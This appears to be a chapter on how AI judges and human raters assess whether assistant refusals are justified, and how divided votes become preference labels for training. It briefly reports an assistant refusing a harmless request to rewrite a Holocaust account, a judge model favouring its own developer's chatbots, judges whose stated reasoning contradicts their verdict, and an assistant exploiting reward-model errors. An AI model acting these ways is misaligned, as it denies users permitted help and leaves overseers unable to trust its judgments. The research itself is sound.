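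The researchers also correlated each AI judge's scores with the average of the students' scores. The correlations were 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. The researchers infer that the AI judges are reliable but not valid, because the judges share a pattern of judgment that differs from that of humans.

The inference may be right, but these correlations are weak evidence for it, because noisy scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. If one student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of three students:

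(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a judge that rated each assessment's completeness without error would have a correlation of only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) with the students' average score. The AI judges also make errors. If their reliability is 0.41, the expected correlation is about 0.31 (the square root of 0.23 × 0.41), even if they and the students were assessing the same quality. The three observed correlations average 0.24. This calculation is rough, because it treats alpha as a reliability coefficient and the sample is small, but it suggests that the students' scores are too noisy to show whether the AI judges were measuring something else.

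The scores for the separate steps are better evidence of a real difference. With every prompt, the students found GPT-5.4 weakest on the last step, which covers necessity and balancing. With two of the prompts, the AI judges instead gave their lowest scores to the legitimate aim step, and Raina and colleagues report that the judges overrated the last step. A developer who relied on AI judges might therefore miss weak reasoning about the hardest part of the test.

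### Judging against a long document

In other studies, AI judges applied a written standard themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used OpenAI's Model Spec as the standard. They wrote requests that force an assistant to trade one value against another, such as one for a one-paragraph pitch promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. They then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole Spec and had them judge whether OpenAI models' responses complied with it.

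Across 5,000 responses, Fleiss' kappa for agreement among Claude, Gemini and o3 was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged, plus some others, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of responses. They disagreed on 32.5%, so each must have flagged many responses that the other accepted.

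In one disputed response, the assistant refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. The user wanted to make the story more relatable to friends, and the assistant suggested sharing it as it was. Gemini accepted the refusal because the Spec lets an assistant push back, like a conscientious employee, on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude rejected it because the Spec lets users transform material they provide. Both passages were relevant, and the Spec did not settle which should prevail.

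Zhang and colleagues checked examples of disagreement and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. They deliberately used difficult requests, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones. Newer judges might also do better, and OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec.

When judges disagree this much, the rule for combining their verdicts greatly affects the results. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' responses failed for 9.7% of requests if two of the three judges had to fail a response, and for 49.4% if one judge was enough.

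### Judging one narrow question

AI judges do better on narrow questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent on them. Each judgment was a yes or no about one response and one rule, such as whether the chatbot claimed to have a body or a childhood. On 90 responses, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human raters (kappa 0.71) almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.76).

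A second study, with 20 new responses for each of nine rules, was less favourable to the AI judges. The table shows percentage agreement for three of the rules and overall:

| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 95.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
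| Tactics to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

Whether a chatbot has invented a childhood is close to a factual question. The flattery rule requires a small judgment of proportion, because a judge has to decide whether the praise exceeds what the user's message warrants. People agreed on it 90% of the time, so the rule was clear enough for them, but all three AI judges did much worse. Twenty responses per rule is a small sample, but the result suggests that splitting the proportionality test into narrow questions may not help AI judges much with balancing.

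The three judges also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of responses for tactics to prolong the conversation, while Claude flagged 49.3%. Yet they ranked the tested chatbots in almost the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96 between their rankings. Rankings can be stable despite disagreements on individual responses because they average thousands of verdicts. Two judges gave the same verdict on 74.3% to 86.4% of individual responses, depending on the pair. A developer who only wants to know which of two assistants refuses too much could use any of these judges, but one who needs a verdict on the councillor item would often get a different answer after switching judges.

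### Asking the same judge again

An AI judge can also give different answers when asked about the same case more than once. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 set-ups, some of which used the same model but allowed it more or less reasoning. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had been divided. When the AI judges were given only the facts and the legal question, they gave their most common answer in 71% to 97% of repeated runs, depending on the set-up.

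The AI judges then read an argument for each side, written by other AI models. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order usually matters much more than ordinary variation between runs, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its lower reasoning setting, gave its most common answer 89% of the time, so random variation alone could produce different verdicts in up to 20% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.89 × 0.11). Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts, so order may not have affected it at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher setting, gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so random variation should produce different verdicts in at most 6% of pairs. Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, which looks like a real effect.

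The quality of the argument mattered too. Each AI advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so if only the merits counted, each should have won about half the time. But the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of this effect is desirable, because a good argument can raise a point the judge would otherwise miss. However, giving the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments only slightly reduced the differences between them, which suggests that presentation mattered as well.

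Refusals often include reasons for refusing. A user who asks for satire gets none whether the model replies "I can't help with that" or writes three considerate sentences about a family's privacy, but an AI judge may find the longer refusal easier to justify. A developer can check for this by having the judge rate the same refusal with different explanations attached.

Low sensitivity to arguments is not always a good sign. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting was the hardest judge to sway on Suttle and Lillis's main measure, but it also changed its verdict in 58% of reversals, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. It probably resisted good arguments because it could not tell them from bad ones.

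Randomness can also hide bias. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had AI models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases, then changed details that should not matter, such as the defendant's gender or whether the court broadcast the trial online. With the models on their least random setting, the sentence changed in roughly 15% to 18% of cases. Some of those changes may be random, since the same prompt can produce different answers even on that setting. But 14 of 15 models showed more statistically significant biases than chance would explain. The models whose sentences varied most had the fewest detectable biases, perhaps because the randomness hid them. Most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and do not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

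A model's overall accuracy can also stay stable while its individual answers change. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question about the right to water, usually five times. Each model's overall accuracy had a spread of only one or two percentage points, but as with framing effects, changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

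Running an item several times and taking the majority answer is an easy way to reduce random variation. If a judge gives its most common answer 89% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will match that answer about 97% of the time. This makes the judge more consistent, but if its most common answer is wrong, it will give that wrong answer more often.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

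Using several AI judges instead of one would be a stronger safeguard if their mistakes were independent. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco's *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they are. The researchers asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable quantity of 25 things that matter in law, such as the number of days a government may detain an immigrant before deportation. About half of their 500 human participants answered the same questions, while the rest gave the quantity they considered ideal.

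The models' answers usually varied less than people's. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, most models answered 24, as if the law had a fixed rule, while people's answers were more spread out. There were exceptions, such as immigrant detention, where the models' answers varied much more than people's.

The models' low variation is less welcome because their answers sometimes clustered away from the typical human answer. The median person thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the median model answer was 5%. For immigrant detention, the median human answer was 10 days and the median model answer was 90. Patel and colleagues see a tendency to favour governments and corporations, though they call for more research. A judge with that tendency might also be too ready to accept a company's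 reasons for refusing a user. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and might have come closer to the human answers if they had been allowed to reason.

Patel and colleagues suggest several causes for the similarity. Developers train their models to predict the next word in overlapping collections of web pages, then refine them with similar methods. If most of the training text treats divorce as a private matter, the models may all give the councillor's privacy more weight than a panel of voters would. These explanations would account for similar answers from competing companies' models, but the study did not test them.

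Shared mistakes limit how accurate a panel of AI judges can be. Suppose that all models misread the same 15% of refusals, and that each judge also reverses its answer at random on 5% of all items. Two judges will agree 90.5% of the time, but each will be right only about 81.5% of the time. A panel of five will be right about 85% of the time, and adding more judges will not help because they all misread the same items. The lenient reading that most models gave in the Thai bar exam study may be an example of a shared mistake, although the strict reading was not clearly correct.

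Models from one company may share further biases. Huang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as judges of the same responses. Claude was more lenient towards every chatbot, but the gap between the judges was 5.6 percentage points wider for chatbots made by Anthropic, its developer. Part of this extra gap arose because the judges also differed in how they treated well-behaved chatbots from other companies. After accounting for this, a gap of about 4 points remained for the Claude Opus models. Using judges from several companies reduces this favouritism but does not remove mistakes shared by models across the industry.

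### Whether the written steps produced the verdict

An AI judge can write a paragraph on each step of the test and then give a verdict that does not depend on any of them. This nearly happened in one of the free-expression cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, in which a prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's relatives had sent him. He said that they contained physiotherapy exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. The expert had prompted GPT-5.4 to predict a violation and stop if the restriction had no basis in national law. GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the restriction was not lawful, but it did not firmly draw that conclusion, and it went on to the next steps instead of stopping.

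The European court found the restriction lawful and proportionate, partly because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analysis omitted that practical point, and its proportionality step scored 2 out of 5.

The expert's prompt, as printed, also ends with a backwards instruction, which tells the model to predict a violation if the restriction can be defended as necessary and no violation if it cannot. A model that analysed the cases correctly and then followed this instruction would have been wrong about most of them. The prompt that drew on the court's guide stated the rule correctly, and the reported results imply that both prompts led to the same 22 predictions. So unless the printed prompt differs from the one the researchers used, GPT-5.4 seems to have ignored an explicit rule about how to turn its analysis into a verdict. That was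 sensible here, but a developer who writes an unusual ruling on purpose needs the judge to follow it.

Suttle and Lillis noticed that an AI judge occasionally gave reasoning that favoured one party and then named the other as the winner. They did not count these cases, because that would have meant checking the reasoning in 24,000 trials.

Most of a model's reasoning may be hidden. GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, and wrote assessments of 960 to 1,340 tokens. OpenAI returns at most a short summary of the hidden reasoning, and when the prompt had no list of steps, that summary was empty half the time. The written assessment may accurately describe how the model reached its prediction, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against the full reasoning.

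A developer can test whether an AI judge's verdict depends on a step by changing the finding at that step and keeping the rest the same. For the councillor item, the developer could tell the judge to accept that the discreet satire protects the councillor as well as a refusal does, and then run the item again with the opposite finding. Under the first finding, the refusal should fail because the satire also gives the user more. Under the second, the verdict should depend on balancing. If the judge gives the same verdict with much the same explanation both times, the necessity step probably doesn't affect its verdict.

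As with human raters, it is safer to have a program compute the verdict from the answers to each step, and to put each question in a separate prompt.

### Checks for reliability and validity

Developers can test an AI judge's reliability by repeating an item, reversing the order of the arguments, or switching to another company's model. A judge that outputs "unjustified" every time will pass the first two tests, and its verdicts will always match those of any other judge that does the same. Developers therefore also need checks that such a judge would fail.

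One way to assess an AI judge is to compare its accuracy with the accuracy of giving the same answer every time. In the free-expression cases that baseline was 77%, which made GPT-5.4's results look much less impressive. A sample with equal numbers of clearly justified and clearly unjustified refusals lowers the baseline to 50%.

Another check is to change a fact and see whether the answer changes as it should. Changing the councillor's party should not change any answer unless the guidance makes party relevant. If the local paper has already printed every detail of the divorce, a judge that had treated the details as secret should become much less confident that refusing protects anyone. The judge that always answers "unjustified" passes the party check but fails the newspaper check.

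This method works for balancing too, even if nobody knows where the right balance lies. Suppose the user also wants the satire to include the address of the school that the councillor's children attend. Adding the address can only strengthen the case for refusing the request as written. If a judge accepts a refusal of the original request but rejects a refusal of the version with the address, at least one verdict must be wrong.

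Comparison with people is still necessary, because an AI judge can pass all these checks and still weigh satire against privacy in a way that hardly anyone would accept. But the human answers have to be reliable enough to serve as a standard. In the study of the right to water, two people rated 40 open-ended answers for how well they covered a set of model remedies. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.42, but kappa was only 0.02 after Thais and colleagues converted the ratings into "correct" and "incorrect". The two people ranked the answers somewhat similarly but set different thresholds for a good answer, so no automated judge could have agreed closely with both of them.

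Averaging over more raters gives a more reliable score, but the number needed depends on how well they agree. By the formula used above for the law students, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 40 raters if alpha is 0.09, but only four if alpha is 0.5. Improving the rating form is therefore usually cheaper than recruiting more raters. For the law students, asking directly which of two assessments handled necessity better might have revealed more than scores that were nearly all 4 or 5.

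Human raters should answer before they see the AI judge's verdict. How often they agree with each other is then a fair target for how often the judge should agree with them, as in Huang and colleagues' study. It is also worth recording whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than the raters, because a consistently lenient judge can do more damage in training than one that makes random mistakes.

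The developer should also set aside some human answers while adjusting the judge's instructions. Thais and colleagues scored the open-ended answers with a program that measured their similarity to the model remedies, and chose the pass mark that best matched their two raters. The program agreed with the raters at a kappa of 0.54 on the answers they had used to choose the pass mark. When they tested each answer with a pass mark chosen from the other 39, kappa fell to 0.12.

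## Turning the answers into training labels

Whether people or AI judges apply the test, a developer has to combine several sets of answers before training an assistant on them. Suppose three raters judge the refusal to write about the councillor's divorce, and all accept that the refusal had a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a suitable means. Rater A thinks that even a discreet satire would draw attention to the divorce, and that privacy outweighs satire. Rater B agrees that it would draw attention but thinks satire outweighs privacy. Rater C thinks a discreet satire would have protected the councillor just as well as the refusal, but that privacy would outweigh satire if no milder response had worked.

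| | Necessity | Balancing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | pass | pass | justified |
| Rater B | pass | fail | unjustified |
| Rater C | fail | pass | unjustified |
| Majority | pass | pass | unjustified |

At each step, a majority of the raters pass the refusal, but two of the three find it unjustified overall, as in the earlier example where raters split over suitability and necessity.

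### Voting by step or by verdict

Kornhauser and Sager (1986) first studied this problem, now called the doctrinal paradox, in courts where several judges decide a case together. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises Christian List and Philip Pettit's later proof that no voting rule can always avoid the paradox while accepting any consistent set of answers from each voter, counting every voter equally and treating every question alike. A developer therefore has to treat the verdict differently from the steps, either by deriving it from the votes on the steps or by putting it to a direct vote.

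Voting by step approves every refusal that voting by verdict approves, and it can approve others too. If most raters find a refusal justified, those raters have passed it on every step, so it also wins the vote on every step. With three raters, voting by step can even approve a refusal that all of them reject, if each fails it on a different step.

Voting by step is better at correcting mistakes before they reach the verdict. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that four questions each have a right answer and that each rater gets each one wrong one time in ten, independently. A majority of three raters then reaches the right verdict this often:

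| The refusal really | Voting by step | Voting by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| passes all four questions | 89% | 73% |
| fails one question | 97% | 98% |

One reason to vote by verdict is that B and C may simply hold different values, rather than have made a mistake. If so, a developer who records "justified" trains the assistant on a conclusion that most raters reject. The burden of justification is another reason, since a refusal that does not convince most raters has arguably not met it.

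Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would first discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, and whether the issues are independent. A developer should choose the method before seeing any answers. Otherwise it could pick whichever method gives the result it wants.

### From a verdict to a preference

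"Unjustified" describes one response, but a preference label compares two. The councillor request has three possible responses (the refusal, the discreet satire and the full satire), so there are three pairs to label. Each finding settles only one of them:

| Finding | Label |
|---|---|
| The refusal fails necessity because of the discreet satire | Discreet satire above refusal |
| The refusal fails balancing | Full satire above refusal |
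| The refusal passes balancing | Refusal above full satire |

Raters already compare responses when they answer the necessity question. A rater who answers "yes" to both of the form's questions about the discreet satire has found it no worse for the councillor than the refusal and better for the user. The rater can therefore rank it above the refusal without weighing privacy against satire.

In the balancing step, raters compare the refusal with the full satire, because the form's instructions are to suppose that no milder response would have worked. A refusal can therefore pass both steps without being better than the discreet satire. A rater may think that refusing protects the councillor slightly better than the discreet satire does, which passes necessity, but that this advantage is not worth losing the whole piece. To label the refusal and the discreet satire as a pair, the developer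 has to ask whether the extra protection justifies the extra loss.

For the remaining pair, raters test whether leaving out the private details is a proportionate restriction. Under the sample ruling on marriage, protecting those details outweighs the user's interest in them, so the discreet satire ranks above the full one. Together with the ruling on attention, this puts the discreet satire first, the refusal second and the full satire last.

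Labelling pairs also makes the doctrinal paradox less of a problem. In the opening example, the raters prefer the refusal to the full satire by two to one. Only C has ranked the discreet satire above the refusal, and A and B still need to answer the question about extra protection. The developer can collect both labels without deciding whether the refusal was justified overall.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) automated the step from verdicts to preferences. A language model records facts about the request and each response, such as the topic and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn these facts into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the preferred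 one, and a pair with the same verdict gets no label.

Anyone can recompute these labels from the stored facts, but Lyu and Rahmani stress that the model may have recorded those facts wrongly. The fixed ranking also settles many comparisons in advance. A discreet response that counted as partial compliance would rank below any justified refusal. If the model instead classed the councillor piece as fiction on a privacy topic, both satires would count as helpful compliance, and the pair would get no label.

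### What a model learns from a two-to-one vote

Suppose three raters compare the two satires and prefer the discreet one by two votes to one. The developer can record a certain win (a label of 1), the share of votes (2/3) or a tie (1/2). It can also remove the pair or refer it to a panel.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, train reward models with a loss function that accepts any label z from 0 to 1:

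loss = −z × ln(p) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability, according to the model, that a rater prefers the discreet satire. It depends on the difference between the two scores, as in the formula for preference labels given earlier. Training changes that difference in proportion to z − p:

| Model's current p | Push with a label of 1 | Push with a label of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 | +0.17 |
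| 67% | +0.33 | 0 |
| 95% | +0.05 | −0.28 |

With a label of 1, training on this pair alone would widen the score difference without limit, though more and more slowly. With a label of 2/3, training widens the difference only until it reaches about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and narrows it if it is larger. Entering the three votes as separate examples gives the same target, because two of them increase the difference and one decreases it.

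Two thirds is only a rough estimate of what a larger group would say, because a panel of three will sometimes be divided even when 90% of all raters would agree. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that when each image had only a few votes, cycling through the individual votes during training worked better than training on the share. With many votes per image, the two methods worked equally well.

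### Experiments with divided labels

Divided votes are common in preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found them in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Most of the disagreements came from differences in taste or ambiguous requests. Ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. Even models trained on every individual vote did this, so models don't reliably learn the result that the calculation above shows would minimise the loss. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response were somewhat better at identifying divisive pairs.

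Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained the same reward models on vote shares and on majority labels. Neither was consistently more accurate. For one mid-sized model and dataset, majority labels did better on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and vote shares on another (59.3% against 57.1%). Vote shares usually gave more realistic probabilities. The difference was clearer when the researchers used the reward models to train a small assistant. With the majority-label model, the assistant soon got worse because it learned to exploit errors in the scores, but it did not decline this rapidly with the vote-share model.

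Training on vote shares may have less effect elsewhere. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, it had less effect on how closely the predictions matched the raters overall than on where they matched.

Recording a two-to-one vote as a tie discards the majority's preference, so ties make more sense when the raters themselves see no winner. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about one percentage point when a quarter of the training pairs were ties, but that gain is roughly the size of the variation between training runs. Training only on ties failed, since a model can fit such data by giving every response the same score.

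Recording near-ties as wins can do more damage. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, studied DPO, which trains an assistant directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding pairs of nearly equal quality, each with a nominal winner, made translations and summaries worse. Two versions of DPO that treated these pairs as ties avoided this decline.

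In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with DPO on human preferences. Removing the pairs about which raters were least confident raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 45.2%. Their own method reached 46.6%. It estimates each rater's reliability, drops pairs that it infers to be ties, and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. With a Qwen model, however, their method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

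The method estimates a rater's reliability from how well their answers fit everyone else's. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but it could also discount a careful rater who consistently gives free expression more weight than the others do.

Other studies of removing training data also report mixed results. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports gains on almost all benchmarks after removing pairs whose labels disagreed with a separate reward model. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only feedback on which several evaluators agreed, and found a clearer benefit for one model than for another. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found that close pairs were worse training material than clear ones, but it also cites evidence that removing difficult pairs can do harm.

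Removing items that raters disagree on is especially risky for a developer who wants to teach an assistant when to refuse. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used a model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a benchmark, and 21 of them involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. Benchmarks may not show what an assistant loses when it is trained without such items. On pairs where people disagreed about whether to comply, an AI judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

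Filtering out conflicts between the steps would be even worse, because it would remove nearly every item that depends on balancing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, used datasets with separate preferences on several aspects of each response. In one of them, nearly 30% of samples contained conflicts, and training on the 30% of the data with the least conflict beat training on everything. But the researchers assumed that the aspects were compatible, so they treated conflict as a sign of bad data. In a proportionality test, raters balance because there is a conflict. A refusal, for example, protects the councillor better than the full satire does but serves the user worse.

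Labels that raters disagree on can be referred to a panel. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a system in which three AI raters label images. If they disagree, they see one another's reasons and decide again. If they still disagree, three stronger models settle the label by majority vote. Referral makes sense when raters lack a fact or the guidance is unclear, because a panel can supply the fact or write a ruling. When raters disagree over values, though, a panel mostly replaces their values with its own.

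### A worked pilot

Two recent projects suggest a realistic size for a human-labelled set. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people checked whether 185 responses were refusals and reached a kappa of 0.946. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) measured agreement on how harmful 225 borderline prompts were and found a kappa of only 0.55. Even so, replacing a dataset's original labels with that project's human labels raised a safety classifier's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.800 to 0.811.

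The pilot below is invented, including its thresholds and results. A developer collects 280 refusals, which a separate panel has already sorted into 230 borderline cases and 50 easy ones. Each refusal comes with a discreet alternative and a full one, and every rater sees the same facts. Published policies settle the question of legal basis, so five raters, working alone from fixed guidance, answer only the other four questions for each item. Four weeks later, they judge 40 of the borderline items again in a new order.

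If two raters agree on 80% of 230 items, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With 50 items, it would be about 11.

Before anyone sees the answers, the developer adopts this rule:

1. If two or more raters fail a refusal on aim or suitability, it goes to a panel.
2. For necessity and balancing, if alpha is at least 0.67, a vote of at least four to one settles the answer, and a three-to-two vote goes to the panel.
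3. If alpha is lower but raters repeat at least 90% of their own answers, the developer records the share of votes.
4. If both figures are lower, the question produces no labels until the team has rewritten it and tested it again.

The first part of the rule sends 30 refusals to the panel and leaves 200. These are the invented results for the borderline items, with necessity and balancing calculated on the remaining 200:

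| Question | Agreement between two raters | Alpha | Same answer when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | 95% | 0.35 | 98% |
| Suitability | 93% | 0.61 | 96% |
| Necessity | 86% | 0.72 | 93% |
| Balancing | 70% | 0.39 | 92% |

Alpha is low for aim because 96% of the answers are "yes". The low alpha for balancing reflects real disagreement between raters. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation because the raters give the same answers when asked again.

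Agreement on necessity meets the threshold of 0.67, although a stricter developer would require the lower end of alpha's confidence interval to meet it. On 100 refusals, at least four of the five raters say that the discreet response protects as well and gives the user more, and the developer records each as a certain win for the discreet response. Recording a four-to-one vote as 0.8 would be misleading, because the dissenting rater has only denied that the discreet response protects as well, and has not voted for the refusal. Raters split three to two on another 20 refusals, which go to the panel. The other 80 pass necessity, so ranking them against the discreet response requires the question about extra protection, which the developer leaves for a second round.

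Balancing falls under the third part of the rule. Each of the 200 refusals gets a label comparing it with the full response. The winning response's label is the share of raters who chose it, which is 1 for the 80 unanimous cases, 0.8 for the 60 split four to one, and 0.6 for the 60 split three to two. In total, the pilot produces 300 labels from 200 refusals.

The panel reviews 50 refusals. For each one, it adds any missing fact, clarifies any unclear ruling, and passes the item to five new raters who have not heard the discussion. If at least four of them agree on the disputed question, the developer uses their answer as the training label. Otherwise, the developer leaves that question out of training but keeps the individual votes, so that it can rebuild the labels if it later changes the rule.
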